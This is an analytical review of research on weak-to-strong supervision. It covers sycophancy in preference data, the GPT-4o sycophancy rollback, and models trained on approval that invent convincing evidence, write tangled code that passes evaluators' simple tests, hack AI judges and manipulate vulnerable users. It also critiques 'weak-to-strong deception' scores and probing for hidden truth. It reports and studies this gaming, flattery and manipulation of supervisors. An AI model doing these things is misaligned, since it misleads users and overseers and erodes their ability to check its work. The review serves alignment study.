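In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how strongly the answers in three preference datasets validated users' claims. HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues used, comes from crowd-workers playing the part of users. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users of a public website, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less validating than the alternative.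 The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Dataset | More validating | Less validating | Difference | Difference on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the average preference for validation comes from valid claims. The exception is the strong preference for validating invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that bias would be strongest in this setting, because a person who holds a misconception tends to favour answers that share it. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so comparing them is not a clean test of the conjecture.

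### More convincing but no more accurate

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. For the questions, they used either a reward model built for the task or a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. They then gave 35 experienced readers up to three minutes to judge each answer and 10 programming students up to ten minutes to judge each program.

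| Task | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of problems doesn't explain the increase. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed people's simple tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

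However, this may not be what ordinary RLHF does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the text the questions were about. The student saw only the beginning of it, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models therefore had no good way to reward correct answers, and the student usually had no way to work them out.

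Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full text, switched to a newer student and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they again withheld some of the text but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but it also didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on other details of the setup too. They did not repeat the human judgements or retrain the models on the other two tasks.

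According to the ICLR Blogposts reanalysis, Wen and colleagues regard limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. This is reasonable for a weak supervisor, who often can't check an answer. But a strong student should know more than its supervisor, and the student in the reading task usually lacked the facts. It could do little to improve its answers, so persuasion was almost the only way to raise its score. The experiment therefore can't show what a student would do if it could also raise its score by being right.

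Search can exploit a judge that has all the information it needs. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school-level mathematics problems, with a fixed language model as the judge. These are some of the results after about 150 steps:

| Student's parameters | Judge's parameters | Student's accuracy | Wrong answers that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
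| 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6 billion | 61% → 47% | 55% → 99% |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 22% → 54% |

Many of the wrong answers the judge accepted were fluent solutions with an arithmetic slip. In one, every step was correct except the final sum, which came to 31 instead of 41. Rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval raised the larger student's accuracy by 5.4 points but made no clear difference to the smaller student's. Within a family of models, larger judges were harder to fool, but even a judge more than 15 times the student's size ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

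*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that a judge that hears only one advocate also errs mostly by endorsing wrong answers. In a pairing of models with 120 and 20 billion parameters, such endorsements made up 75–82% of the judge's errors. Egashira and colleagues found that this kind of error does the most harm in reinforcement learning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training with a deliberately weakened judge, whose verdicts became less reliable as training went on.

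An extreme case is a reward for persuasion alone. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes 1,221 games in which a model earned its reward almost entirely by changing another model's belief. The evidence in each game was fixed, so the experimenters could check whether the model had fabricated any. Training substantially amplified several misaligned tactics.

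### Does training on approval increase sycophancy?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a chatbot model used by millions of people, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

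Small trials had not revealed the problem, because the users in them liked the new model. A trial that relies on users' approval has much the same bias as a reward based on that approval. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company overruled some expert testers who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Because the update combined several changes, we can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

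Controlled evidence is more mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. On a test of flattering advice, for instance, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% before fine-tuning, 74.5% after it and 73.7% after preference training.

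These results don't contradict Shapira and colleagues' theory, because average agreement may hardly change if preference training increases it on some prompts and reduces it on others. Yang and colleagues also point out that many of the example answers came from other AI models that had themselves been through preference training. The new models may therefore have learned flattery by imitation. If so, the students copied a systematic error from fixed examples, although here the supervisor was probably the stronger model.

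An AI judge can also encourage flattery without being told to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage it, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading rules for each. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on these rules and another on rules for the opposite value. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two groups grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The effect is small, and 20 values chosen at random gave differences in both directions.

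Flattery that targets particular people may not show up in averages. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

### Was the supervisor really weaker?

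Few of these studies combined a weaker supervisor with a student that knew the right answer.

| Study | Was the supervisor weaker than the student? | Did the experimenters know the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Possibly: crowd-workers had no way to check facts | Yes for the misconceptions; GPT-4 estimated it for the preference data |
| Wen and colleagues | Only through time limits and missing information | Yes |
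| Shapira and colleagues | Not controlled | Yes |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, training | Not by design | They labelled each claim's validity in advance |
| Yang and colleagues | Not controlled | Only on mathematical and medical questions |
| Wang | No, except for one smaller judge of similar ability | Yes |
| Williams and Carroll | Some simulated users were vulnerable by design | They knew which users were vulnerable |
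| OpenAI | Not measured | No |

The studies with weak or weakened AI judges come closest to testing this, but they mainly measure how accurate the judge remains. They don't establish whether a student able to answer correctly would still give the answer that flatters the judge.

### Could the student learn the supervisor's bias separately?

A capable student might have a theory of its supervisor's mistakes. It would predict both the score the supervisor will give and the score the answer deserves, rather than treating the labels as correct or randomly wrong. A large language model's training data includes a great deal about flattery, so the model could infer that praise will raise a person's rating but is not a legitimate way to improve an answer. People usually object to manipulation once they notice it, so the student could also infer that they would not want it to exploit their bias.

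The student could test its theory by looking for a case where the most flattering answer isn't the best one, pointing out the difference and asking the supervisor which answer it meant to reward. This would work only if the supervisor could then recognize the difference.

There is some evidence that models hold information about both what is true and what a user will agree with. Sharma and colleagues confirmed that chatbots could identify who wrote 15 famous poems, but the same chatbots often repeated a user's wrong attribution. Claude 2's reward model also became less sycophantic when a request for truthful answers preceded the conversation. The network was the same, so it must already have had some ability to judge truth apart from agreement. Even with that request, it fell well short of an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

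A student that can detect its supervisor's bias can still exploit it. Williams and Carroll's models learned to tell vulnerable users from others and used this to get better ratings.

Ordinary training still favours the human simulator, even if the student represents quality and flattery separately. Suppose the labels equal quality + *b* × flattery, and the student predicts quality + *c* × flattery. The student's average squared error is then (*b* − *c*)², which is smallest when *c* = *b* and the student's predictions match the supervisor's labels, including their bias towards flattery.

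Mixing in a small share of clean labels hardly changes this. If they make up a share *p* of the data, the best choice is *c* = (1 − *p*)*b*, so with 1% clean labels the student keeps 99% of the bias. But if the clean labels are marked, the student can learn *c* = 0 for those and *c* = *b* for the rest. We could then attach the clean marker to new questions. On questions that nobody can check, the student might give its own view of the truth, or it might only predict what a more careful supervisor would approve, depending on how it generalizes from the questions that people could check.

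A student that initially leans strongly towards the truth may be slower to copy the supervisor's errors. But Canavan and colleagues found that a salient feature such as agreement can compete with truth even when the labels are unbiased. A more capable student may then copy more of the errors, as the Bayesian account predicts, unless it also learns which habits its supervisor would want it to ignore.

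## What do the weak-to-strong deception experiments show?

The experiments show that when a student is given a second, conflicting goal, many of its new mistakes fall on inputs that its supervisor is unsure about. Ordinary training alone could produce this pattern, so the experiments do not show that the student can detect its supervisor's uncertainty or that it benefits from gaps in the supervisor's knowledge.

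Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) ran the main experiments in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who measured sycophancy after each stage of training.) They raised the concern that a strong student might behave well on everything its supervisor understands and badly on the rest, so that a supervisor checking its work would find nothing wrong.

A student that copies its supervisor's systematic errors is easy to confuse with a deceptive one. Both go wrong where the supervisor can't tell, since a supervisor doesn't recognize its own mistakes.

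### The conflict tax and the deception score

Developers usually train a chatbot towards several goals at once, and some of these conflict. A chatbot trained to be as helpful as possible will answer some requests that a harmless one would refuse. Training a model on one goal can lower its performance on another, a loss that Yang and colleagues call the conflict tax. This can happen without a weak supervisor. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often performed much worse than models trained on only one of them.

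Yang and colleagues asked which inputs pay this tax. They sorted inputs by whether each model knows the right answer, and set out the order in which a well-behaved student should sacrifice them:

| | Supervisor knows | Supervisor does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong model knows** | Third | Last |
| **Strong model does not know** | Second | First |

On this view, a student should first give up answers that neither model is confident in. Answers that only the strong model is confident in should be the last it gives up, because they are the main benefit of weak-to-strong training and the supervisor can't detect when they go wrong. The deception score is the share of the conflict tax that falls on this last group.

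The calculation uses the supervisor, the ceiling model (the strong model trained on correct labels) and two students. The reference student learns only from the supervisor's labels, while the conflicted student also has a conflicting goal.

A new mistake is an input that the reference student gets right and the conflicted student gets wrong. A model "knows" an input if it gives the correct answer a confidence of at least 0.75. The score is then

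deception score = (new mistakes that the ceiling model knows and the supervisor does not) / (all new mistakes)

If the conflicting goal causes 200 new mistakes and 60 of them are in the last area, the score is 0.3.

In one example, a user asks how to steal electricity, and the models have to rank a harmful reply against a harmless one. The supervisor's confidence in the harmless reply was 0.43, and the ceiling model's was 0.99. The reference student narrowly ranked the harmless reply higher, with a confidence of 0.53, but the conflicted student's confidence fell to 0.30, which counts as deception.

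### What the experimenters did

Yang and colleagues used CAI-Harmless, a dataset of prompts with two replies each, one marked as more harmless. They randomly split it into three sets of 4,000 examples. They trained the supervisors and ceiling models on the first set, trained the students on the supervisors' labels for the second, and tested every model on the third.

In the first experiments, four sizes of GPT-2 and two larger OPT models (2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters) learned to score replies, as a reward model does. The students learned from the supervisor's exact confidence on each pair of replies, such as 0.62, rather than from a simple choice between the two.

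The experiments used two kinds of conflict. The explicit version simulated another supervisor who prefers harmful replies. Whenever the student favoured the harmful reply, a second loss term pushed it further towards that reply, with a strength *α* that was usually 0.5. The implicit version, which is more realistic, mixed in 4,000 correctly labelled examples that rewarded helpfulness.

In a second group of experiments, Yang and colleagues trained the language models themselves to prefer one reply over another, mostly with a method called SimPO. Here the supervisor gave only its choice of the better reply. They added Mistral-7B to the models and ran further tests with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters.

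### What they found

In the reward-modelling experiments, every deception score was around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. Scores were higher with more capable strong models and lower with more capable supervisors. The same pattern appeared when students received only verdicts, both with SimPO and with another method, DPO. A comparison of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models of the same size suggested that capability matters, not just size.

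The results also held in several variations. Moving the threshold for "knowing" to 0.70, 0.80 or 0.85 changed the scores slightly but not the trend. Halving *α* to 0.25 lowered the scores. A small pilot with GPT-2 models, in which honesty was the main goal and helpfulness the conflicting one, also produced positive scores.

Yang and colleagues tried to bring the scores down by changing what the supervisor taught:

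| Change to the training | Effect on the deception score |
|---|---|
| Keep only labels that are correct and confident (at least 0.75) | No effective reduction |
| Give less weight to labels the supervisor is unsure about | Limited |
| Have the supervisor train an intermediate model, which then trains the student | Consistently lower, but still substantial |

The researchers were surprised that removing the supervisor's wrong labels didn't help, because they had thought students find the limits of a supervisor's knowledge by seeing its right and wrong labels together. They suggested that students must learn those limits through some deeper mechanism, perhaps from the number of examples the supervisor supplies in each domain.

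The students usually beat their supervisors at reward modelling, but in the SimPO experiments, students of the two smallest supervisors did worse than their supervisors. Each result comes from a single training run.

### How much of the score needs no deception?

Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as a sign of deception, because a well-behaved student should never make new mistakes in the last area. However, a student whose new mistakes fell at random would also have a positive score. If a quarter of the inputs that the reference student gets right are in that area, random mistakes would give a score of 0.25. A score of 0.2 could therefore be no higher than chance.

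Some of the new mistakes may also come from ordinary variation between training runs, and one run of each kind isn't enough to distinguish this variation from the conflict tax. Training the reference student twice and computing a score from the two copies would show how large this variation is.

The rise in the deception score with capability has a similar problem. A more capable strong model knows more, so the last area grows, and more mistakes will fall in it even if nothing else changes. Yang and colleagues recognized this and compared the growth of the score with the growth of the area's share of all inputs, using the largest GPT-2 model as the supervisor. The score grew faster, and they concluded that the main cause is probably a greater tendency to deceive.

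That conclusion doesn't follow if the mistakes are concentrated where the supervisor is unsure. Suppose the supervisor is unsure about 60% of inputs and all the new mistakes fall randomly among these inputs. One strong model knows 20% of these inputs and a more capable one knows 50%. The area grows from 12% to 30% of all inputs, a rise of 18 percentage points, while the score rises by 30 points, from 0.20 to 0.50, even though both models behave in the same way. Both quantities grow by a factor of 2.5, so the comparison would have to use ratios or, better, count only the inputs that the supervisor doesn't know.

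Yang and colleagues also looked for deception with no conflicting goal. Among the inputs that the ceiling model gets right and the ordinary weak-to-strong student gets wrong, they measured the share that only the strong model knows. This share was mostly well above zero and rose with the capability gap. They acknowledge that the result is ambiguous, because as the strong model becomes more capable, more of the supervisor's wrong labels fall on inputs the strong model knows. They could not separate the effect of those labels from active deception.

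Plain copying would produce the same pattern. A student that reproduces its supervisor exactly is wrong only where the supervisor is wrong, and all of those inputs count as unknown to the supervisor. If 60% of them count as known to the ceiling model, the score is 0.6, and it rises as the ceiling model improves, so a student that only copies can appear increasingly deceptive.

### What the explicit-conflict loss does

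A short calculation shows that, in the explicit version of the reward-modelling experiment, the loss itself can shift mistakes towards inputs the supervisor is unsure about.

Let *w* be the supervisor's confidence in the correct reply on some pair, and *m* the student's. If the student is on the right side (*m* of at least 0.5), its loss is the usual one:

−*w* log *m* − (1 − *w*) log(1 − *m*)

This is lowest when *m* = *w*, so the student settles at the supervisor's confidence. If the student is on the wrong side (*m* below 0.5), the conflict adds a term:

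−*w* log *m* − (1 − *w*) log(1 − *m*) − *α* log(1 − *m*)

The slope of this second loss is zero when *w*/*m* = (1 − *w* + *α*)/(1 − *m*), which rearranges to

*m* = *w* / (1 + *α*)

The student can settle there only if this value is below 0.5, which requires *w* to be below (1 + *α*)/2. With *α* = 0.5, the limit is 0.75, the same threshold below which Yang and colleagues class an input as unknown to the supervisor.

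| Supervisor's confidence | Where a student on the right side settles | Where a student on the wrong side settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | Training moves it to the right side |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Training moves it to the right side |

A student might start at 0.45 on a pair where the supervisor's confidence is 0.65. Training without the conflict raises the student to 0.65, so it ends up right, while training with the conflict lowers it to 0.43, so it stays wrong. The conflict therefore causes a new mistake on an input that counts as unknown to the supervisor. If the supervisor's confidence is 0.80, the same student ends up right with or without the conflict. A newly added scoring layer will probably score many pairs wrongly at the start, so this situation should be common.

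The student can do all this without modeling the supervisor or knowing what it could detect, because the supervisor's confidence is already in the loss as the training label. The conflict term adds a penalty only on the wrong side, so a student that settles there has a higher loss and isn't trading harmlessness for reward. At a supervisor confidence of 0.65, the loss is about 1.03 on the wrong side and 0.65 on the right side. The student stays on the wrong side because training follows the local slope of the loss, which doesn't lead across 0.5 from there.

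The calculation treats each pair separately, whereas a real student updates weights shared across pairs and is tested on new ones. The effect should carry over to the extent that the student has learned to predict the supervisor's confidence, which its labels train it to do. The loss also doesn't favor inputs that the ceiling model knows. It explains mistakes where the supervisor is unsure, and the ceiling model's knowledge determines how many of those mistakes count towards the score.

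Changing *α* in the reward-modelling experiment would test this explanation. If it is correct, the edge of the affected region should move with *α*. New mistakes should become rare above a supervisor confidence of 0.625 when *α* is 0.25, and the edge should disappear when *α* is 1. Yang and colleagues reported the effect of a smaller *α* only for the SimPO experiments, which use a different loss.

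### Verdicts, other thresholds and the implicit conflict

The calculation doesn't apply directly to students that receive only the supervisor's verdicts, because the supervisor's confidence never enters their loss. In the explicit SimPO experiments, the conflict term depends on the true ranking instead. If a student ranks a pair wrongly and the supervisor's verdict is right, the verdict pulls the student towards the true ranking at least twice as hard as the conflict term pulls it away, so training on that pair alone can't settle on the wrong ranking.

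But a student learns from many similar pairs at once. Suppose the supervisor labels a share *p* of some group correctly, and the student can't tell which labels are wrong and narrowly prefers the wrong replies. The correct labels then push it towards the correct replies with strength *p*, while the wrong labels and the conflict term push it the other way with strength 1 − *p* + *α*. The second push is stronger whenever *p* is below (1 + *α*)/2, which is again 0.75. This threshold applies to the supervisor's accuracy on similar inputs instead of its confidence. It explains the results only if the supervisor's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy, which Yang and colleagues didn't test.

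Changing the threshold for "knowing" doesn't change the loss, so the exact match at 0.75 can't explain why the trend also appears at other thresholds. Mistakes that the loss confines below 0.75 still count as unknown at thresholds of 0.80 and 0.85, but at 0.70, those between 0.70 and 0.75 count as known. The trend would appear at all the thresholds if new mistakes were generally more common where the supervisor is less sure.

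There is good reason to expect this, including in the implicit conflict. A student trained by an unsure supervisor becomes unsure itself, because the supervisor's labels are either close to 0.5 or contradictory on similar inputs. Further training that favours helpful replies will then overturn these low-confidence answers first. Suppose the reference student matches its supervisor's confidence and the helpfulness examples reduce its log-odds, log(*m*/(1 − *m*)), by 1 on every input. Only the answers with *m* between 0.50 and 0.73 become wrong. All of these new mistakes count as unknown to the supervisor, even though the reduction was the same on every input.

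The electricity example fits this account. The reference student's confidence in the right reply was only 0.53, so a small change was enough to reverse its choice. The supervisor's confidence was 0.43, so it also preferred the wrong reply. The deception score treats every input the supervisor gets wrong as "unknown", even when the supervisor is confident, so some of the student's mistakes may be copies of the supervisor's.

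Weakly held answers would also explain why better labels didn't help. Keeping only the confident, correct labels removes all the harmlessness training on inputs that are difficult for the supervisor, so the student's answers there remain weak and the helpfulness examples can still overturn them. The weighting scheme gives a label with a confidence of 0.55 only a tenth of the full weight, so it adds little harmlessness training where the student needs it most. With an intermediate model, the final student learns from labels with a different pattern of uncertainty, but Yang and colleagues still computed the score from the original supervisor's confidence. The score could fall partly because the student's mistakes now track the intermediate model's uncertainty instead.

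Weakly held answers are a simpler explanation that the experiments didn't rule out, though this doesn't prove that the students weren't deceptive. Yang and colleagues could test this explanation by comparing inputs on which the reference student was equally confident. If the conflicted student still failed more often where the supervisor was unsure, weakly held answers would not fully explain the failures.

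### Confident mistakes in the supervisor's blind spots

Osooli, Batool and colleagues left out the conflicting goal in their 2026 study, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, and looked at how confident the student was. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter one as the student. They used two datasets of human preferences about harmful and harmless replies, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, with 5,000 examples each for the supervisor, the student and the final test.

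In the experiments, the supervisor learned by either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The student then learned from the supervisor's choices, by either SFT or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). This makes four training pipelines, and each was used with two datasets, for eight settings in total.

The experiments' blind-spot score is the share of the student's mistakes on which the student was confidently wrong while the supervisor was unsure. In the main setting, this means the student's confidence in the correct reply is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. A second, broader score also includes cases where the supervisor was confidently wrong too.

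| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Blind-spot score | Broader score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| | SFT → RLAIF | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| | RLHF → SFT | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| | RLHF → RLAIF | 0.457 | 0.486 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.023 | 0.138 |
| | SFT → RLAIF | 0.162 | 0.238 |
| | RLHF → SFT | 0.040 | 0.132 |
| | RLHF → RLAIF | 0.073 | 0.300 |

Seven of the eight blind-spot scores are below 0.17. The eighth is very large, but the same combination scored much lower on the other dataset. Osooli and colleagues take this reversal as evidence that the supervisor's training affects where its blind spots are, because the student's training method was the same.

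Comparing the two scores helps separate blind spots from copying, which the deception score alone can't do. With RLHF followed by RLAIF on HH-RLHF, about three-quarters of the mistakes counted by the broader score occurred where the supervisor was confidently wrong too. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same pipeline produced only about 6% of its mistakes in such cases. We would expect the HH-RLHF result from a student that inherits systematic errors, but the PKU-SafeRLHF result needs another explanation.

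The study's main finding is that the blind-spot score rises with the variance of the student's confidence. The rank correlation is 0.93 across the eight settings and 0.89 without the most extreme one. In an earlier abstract, Osooli and colleagues called this variance the strongest predictor of deception, but in a later version they describe it only as the quantity most strongly associated with deception. They propose using the variance as an early warning, but have not tested whether reducing it helps.

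Part of this correlation probably follows from the definitions, because a student whose confidence always stays near 0.5 has little variance and can't be confidently wrong. The correlation doesn't explain why a student whose confidence is further from 0.5 gets particular cases wrong.

A more serious problem is that the students had barely learned the task. They ranked 47% to 56% of the 5,000 test pairs wrongly, about as many as they would have by guessing. The blind-spot score also doesn't require a ceiling model to answer correctly. Osooli and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes the score easier to compute, but it removes the only evidence that the strong model could have done better. A student that guessed at random, and was highly confident in half of its guesses, would have a blind-spot score of 0.45 if its supervisor were unsure about 90% of the pairs. That is almost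 the same as the highest score in the study. Osooli and colleagues describe the score as a diagnostic, not as definitive proof of strategic intent.

### Is "deception" the right word?

The term "weak-to-strong deception" has begun to spread to other papers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which proposes a way for students to ignore some weak labels, lists it among its limitations and treats it as real. Yang and colleagues go further in their ethics statement, describing the students as intentionally misbehaving where their supervisors lack knowledge.

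Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explains. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that a deceiver must privately keep an accurate picture of the facts, and urges caution in using the word "deception" where researchers can't establish this.

Yang and colleagues did not establish that their students knew the correct answers. They count the strong model as knowing an answer if the ceiling model does, but the ceiling model is a separate copy trained on correct labels that the student never saw. In the electricity example, the ceiling model's confidence was 0.99 and the reference student's was 0.53, so the student may have had no clear answer to conceal. A pretrained model might still represent the right answer internally after training on weak labels, but the deception score doesn't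 measure that.

*AI Deception* (2025) uses a weaker definition of deception that doesn't require intent. It counts any behaviour that leads a receiver to form false beliefs and then act in ways that benefit the system. The experiments don't clearly meet even this definition. The supervisor labels the training data and never sees the student's answers, so it forms no beliefs about them. The student's loss doesn't depend on whether a mistake goes unnoticed, so the student can't benefit from hiding one.

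In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) uses two coin flips to illustrate the general problem. One coin determines whether a system announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other determines whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system will trade and not admit it, which looks like deceit, but neither choice has anything to do with the user's beliefs. Shkolnikov uses the term "utility misattribution" for treating a preference for false information as deceit without showing that the advantage of misleading someone contributes to that preference. Yang and colleagues make this mistake in interpreting their results, because they never varied whether the student would gain from the supervisor's ignorance.

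Researchers can collect better evidence than this. In some of Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of open models, changing what the recipient knew affected a model's preference for a deceptive answer. *When Agents Collude* (2026) measures whether models report their misaligned actions deceptively and keep doing so under follow-up questions. It also uses a weaker model to supervise stronger ones, but that supervision is meant to teach honesty. Such tests don't settle what a model believes, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the difference between strategic and reflexive deception depends on the model's beliefs.

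The weak-to-strong experiments measured failures in the supervisor's blind spot, so "deception" is the wrong word for them. Such failures are dangerous whatever causes them. Suppose a supervisor can check 600 of a student's 1,000 answers, and a conflicting goal causes 10 new mistakes among these and 90 among the rest. The supervisor sees new mistakes in under 2% of the answers it can check, while the rate among the others is 22.5%. It would badly misjudge the student even though the student had hidden nothing.

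## Can the intended answer be recovered despite coherent errors?

A student that has learned its supervisor's error rule often still represents the right answer, and researchers can read that answer out if they have correct labels for the kinds of question the supervisor gets wrong. Without such labels, recovery methods rely on a substitute for the truth, such as the student's confidence or the consistency of its answers. Answers that follow a coherent error rule can score as well on these substitutes as correct answers do.

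### Does the right answer survive training?

Researchers usually look for an unspoken answer with a linear probe on the model's activations. Burns and colleagues compared three ways of using correct labels on some of their language tasks:

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train a probe on the pretrained model | 72% |
| Fine-tune the model on weak labels, then train a probe with correct labels | 78% |
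| Fine-tune the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on flawed labels closed 60% of the gap between the simple probe and full training on correct labels. The probes also did noticeably better than the answers the students gave after ordinary weak-to-strong training, so the students' activations held information that their answers didn't reflect. However, the weak labels came from ordinary small models. The probes also learned from correct labels, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have found this information with weak labels alone.

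Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested errors that follow an explicit rule. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a wrong rule when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another task, Bob's rule labels a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

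Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful prompts. When trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones, it recovered 75%. Probes trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts did almost as well as probes on Alice's (0.862 against 0.867), so learning the wrong rule had erased very little of the model's information about the correct answers.

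Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well as the best probe from any layer, judged only on trusted examples.

These models had an advantage over a weak-to-strong student because they learned the right answers alongside the wrong ones, and a name in the prompt indicated which to give.

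### When a false story replaces the truth

Whether a model trained on wrong answers appears to retain the right ones can depend on how researchers test it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on increasingly wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The model then gave wrong answers to new questions too, but when it had to choose between a wrong option and the true one, it still gave the true one a higher probability. However, the more wrong the training answers were, the less clearly a probe for truthfulness separated answers of that kind from true ones, which suggests that training had changed more than the model's answers.

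Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then trained the model on false versions of 12 facts, using two kinds of data for each. The first kind came from a model instructed to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The second kind described a coherent world in which the false fact was true and had consequences. After the model was trained on the coherent descriptions, the probe usually rated the false statement as truer than the real fact. This happened less often after training on the bare assertions.

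The stories were coherent in a different sense from an error rule, which need not come with any explanation of why it is right. But human mistakes often belong to a larger set of beliefs that support each other. If the finding also holds for weak labels, such mistakes would be harder to undo than isolated ones, because less information about the intended answer would remain for a probe to find.

Models that still represented the true fact strongly while asserting the false one gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often. In the mathematics experiment, the rate of such answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong.

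*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also found that training can weaken a model's internal signal that a statement is false. The original model stuck to a false fact after two rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% to 55% for the trained models, whose falsity signal was much lower. The paper cautions that a lower signal could mean either that the model no longer treats the statement as false or that training changed the representation so that the measuring tool no longer detects it.

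### What does a probe read?

A probe can also mislead in the other direction, by tracking something that only coincides with the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game in which a model learns a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. On the ally's questions, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so the training data can't show which of the two a probe trained on those questions is reading.

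One model learned through rewards to lie to the rival every time. At its final layer, a probe trained on the ally's questions had an AUC of 0.006 on the rival's, so it ranked almost every case backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of question had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first score alone doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. Since the prompt stated the bit, the second probe may only have detected a copy of it.

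The same ambiguity affects weak-to-strong training. If people can supply correct labels only for questions that the supervisor gets right, a probe trained on those labels may be a human simulator. The training labels for Mallen and colleagues' probes were ambiguous too, since Alice's labels matched the model's output, but the probes in the middle layers happened to generalize correctly. Jayabahu likewise found that probes trained on the ally's questions often worked at earlier layers and failed only at later ones. Choosing an earlier layer makes correct generalization more likely, but confirming that a probe tracks the truth requires correct labels for questions that the supervisor gets wrong.

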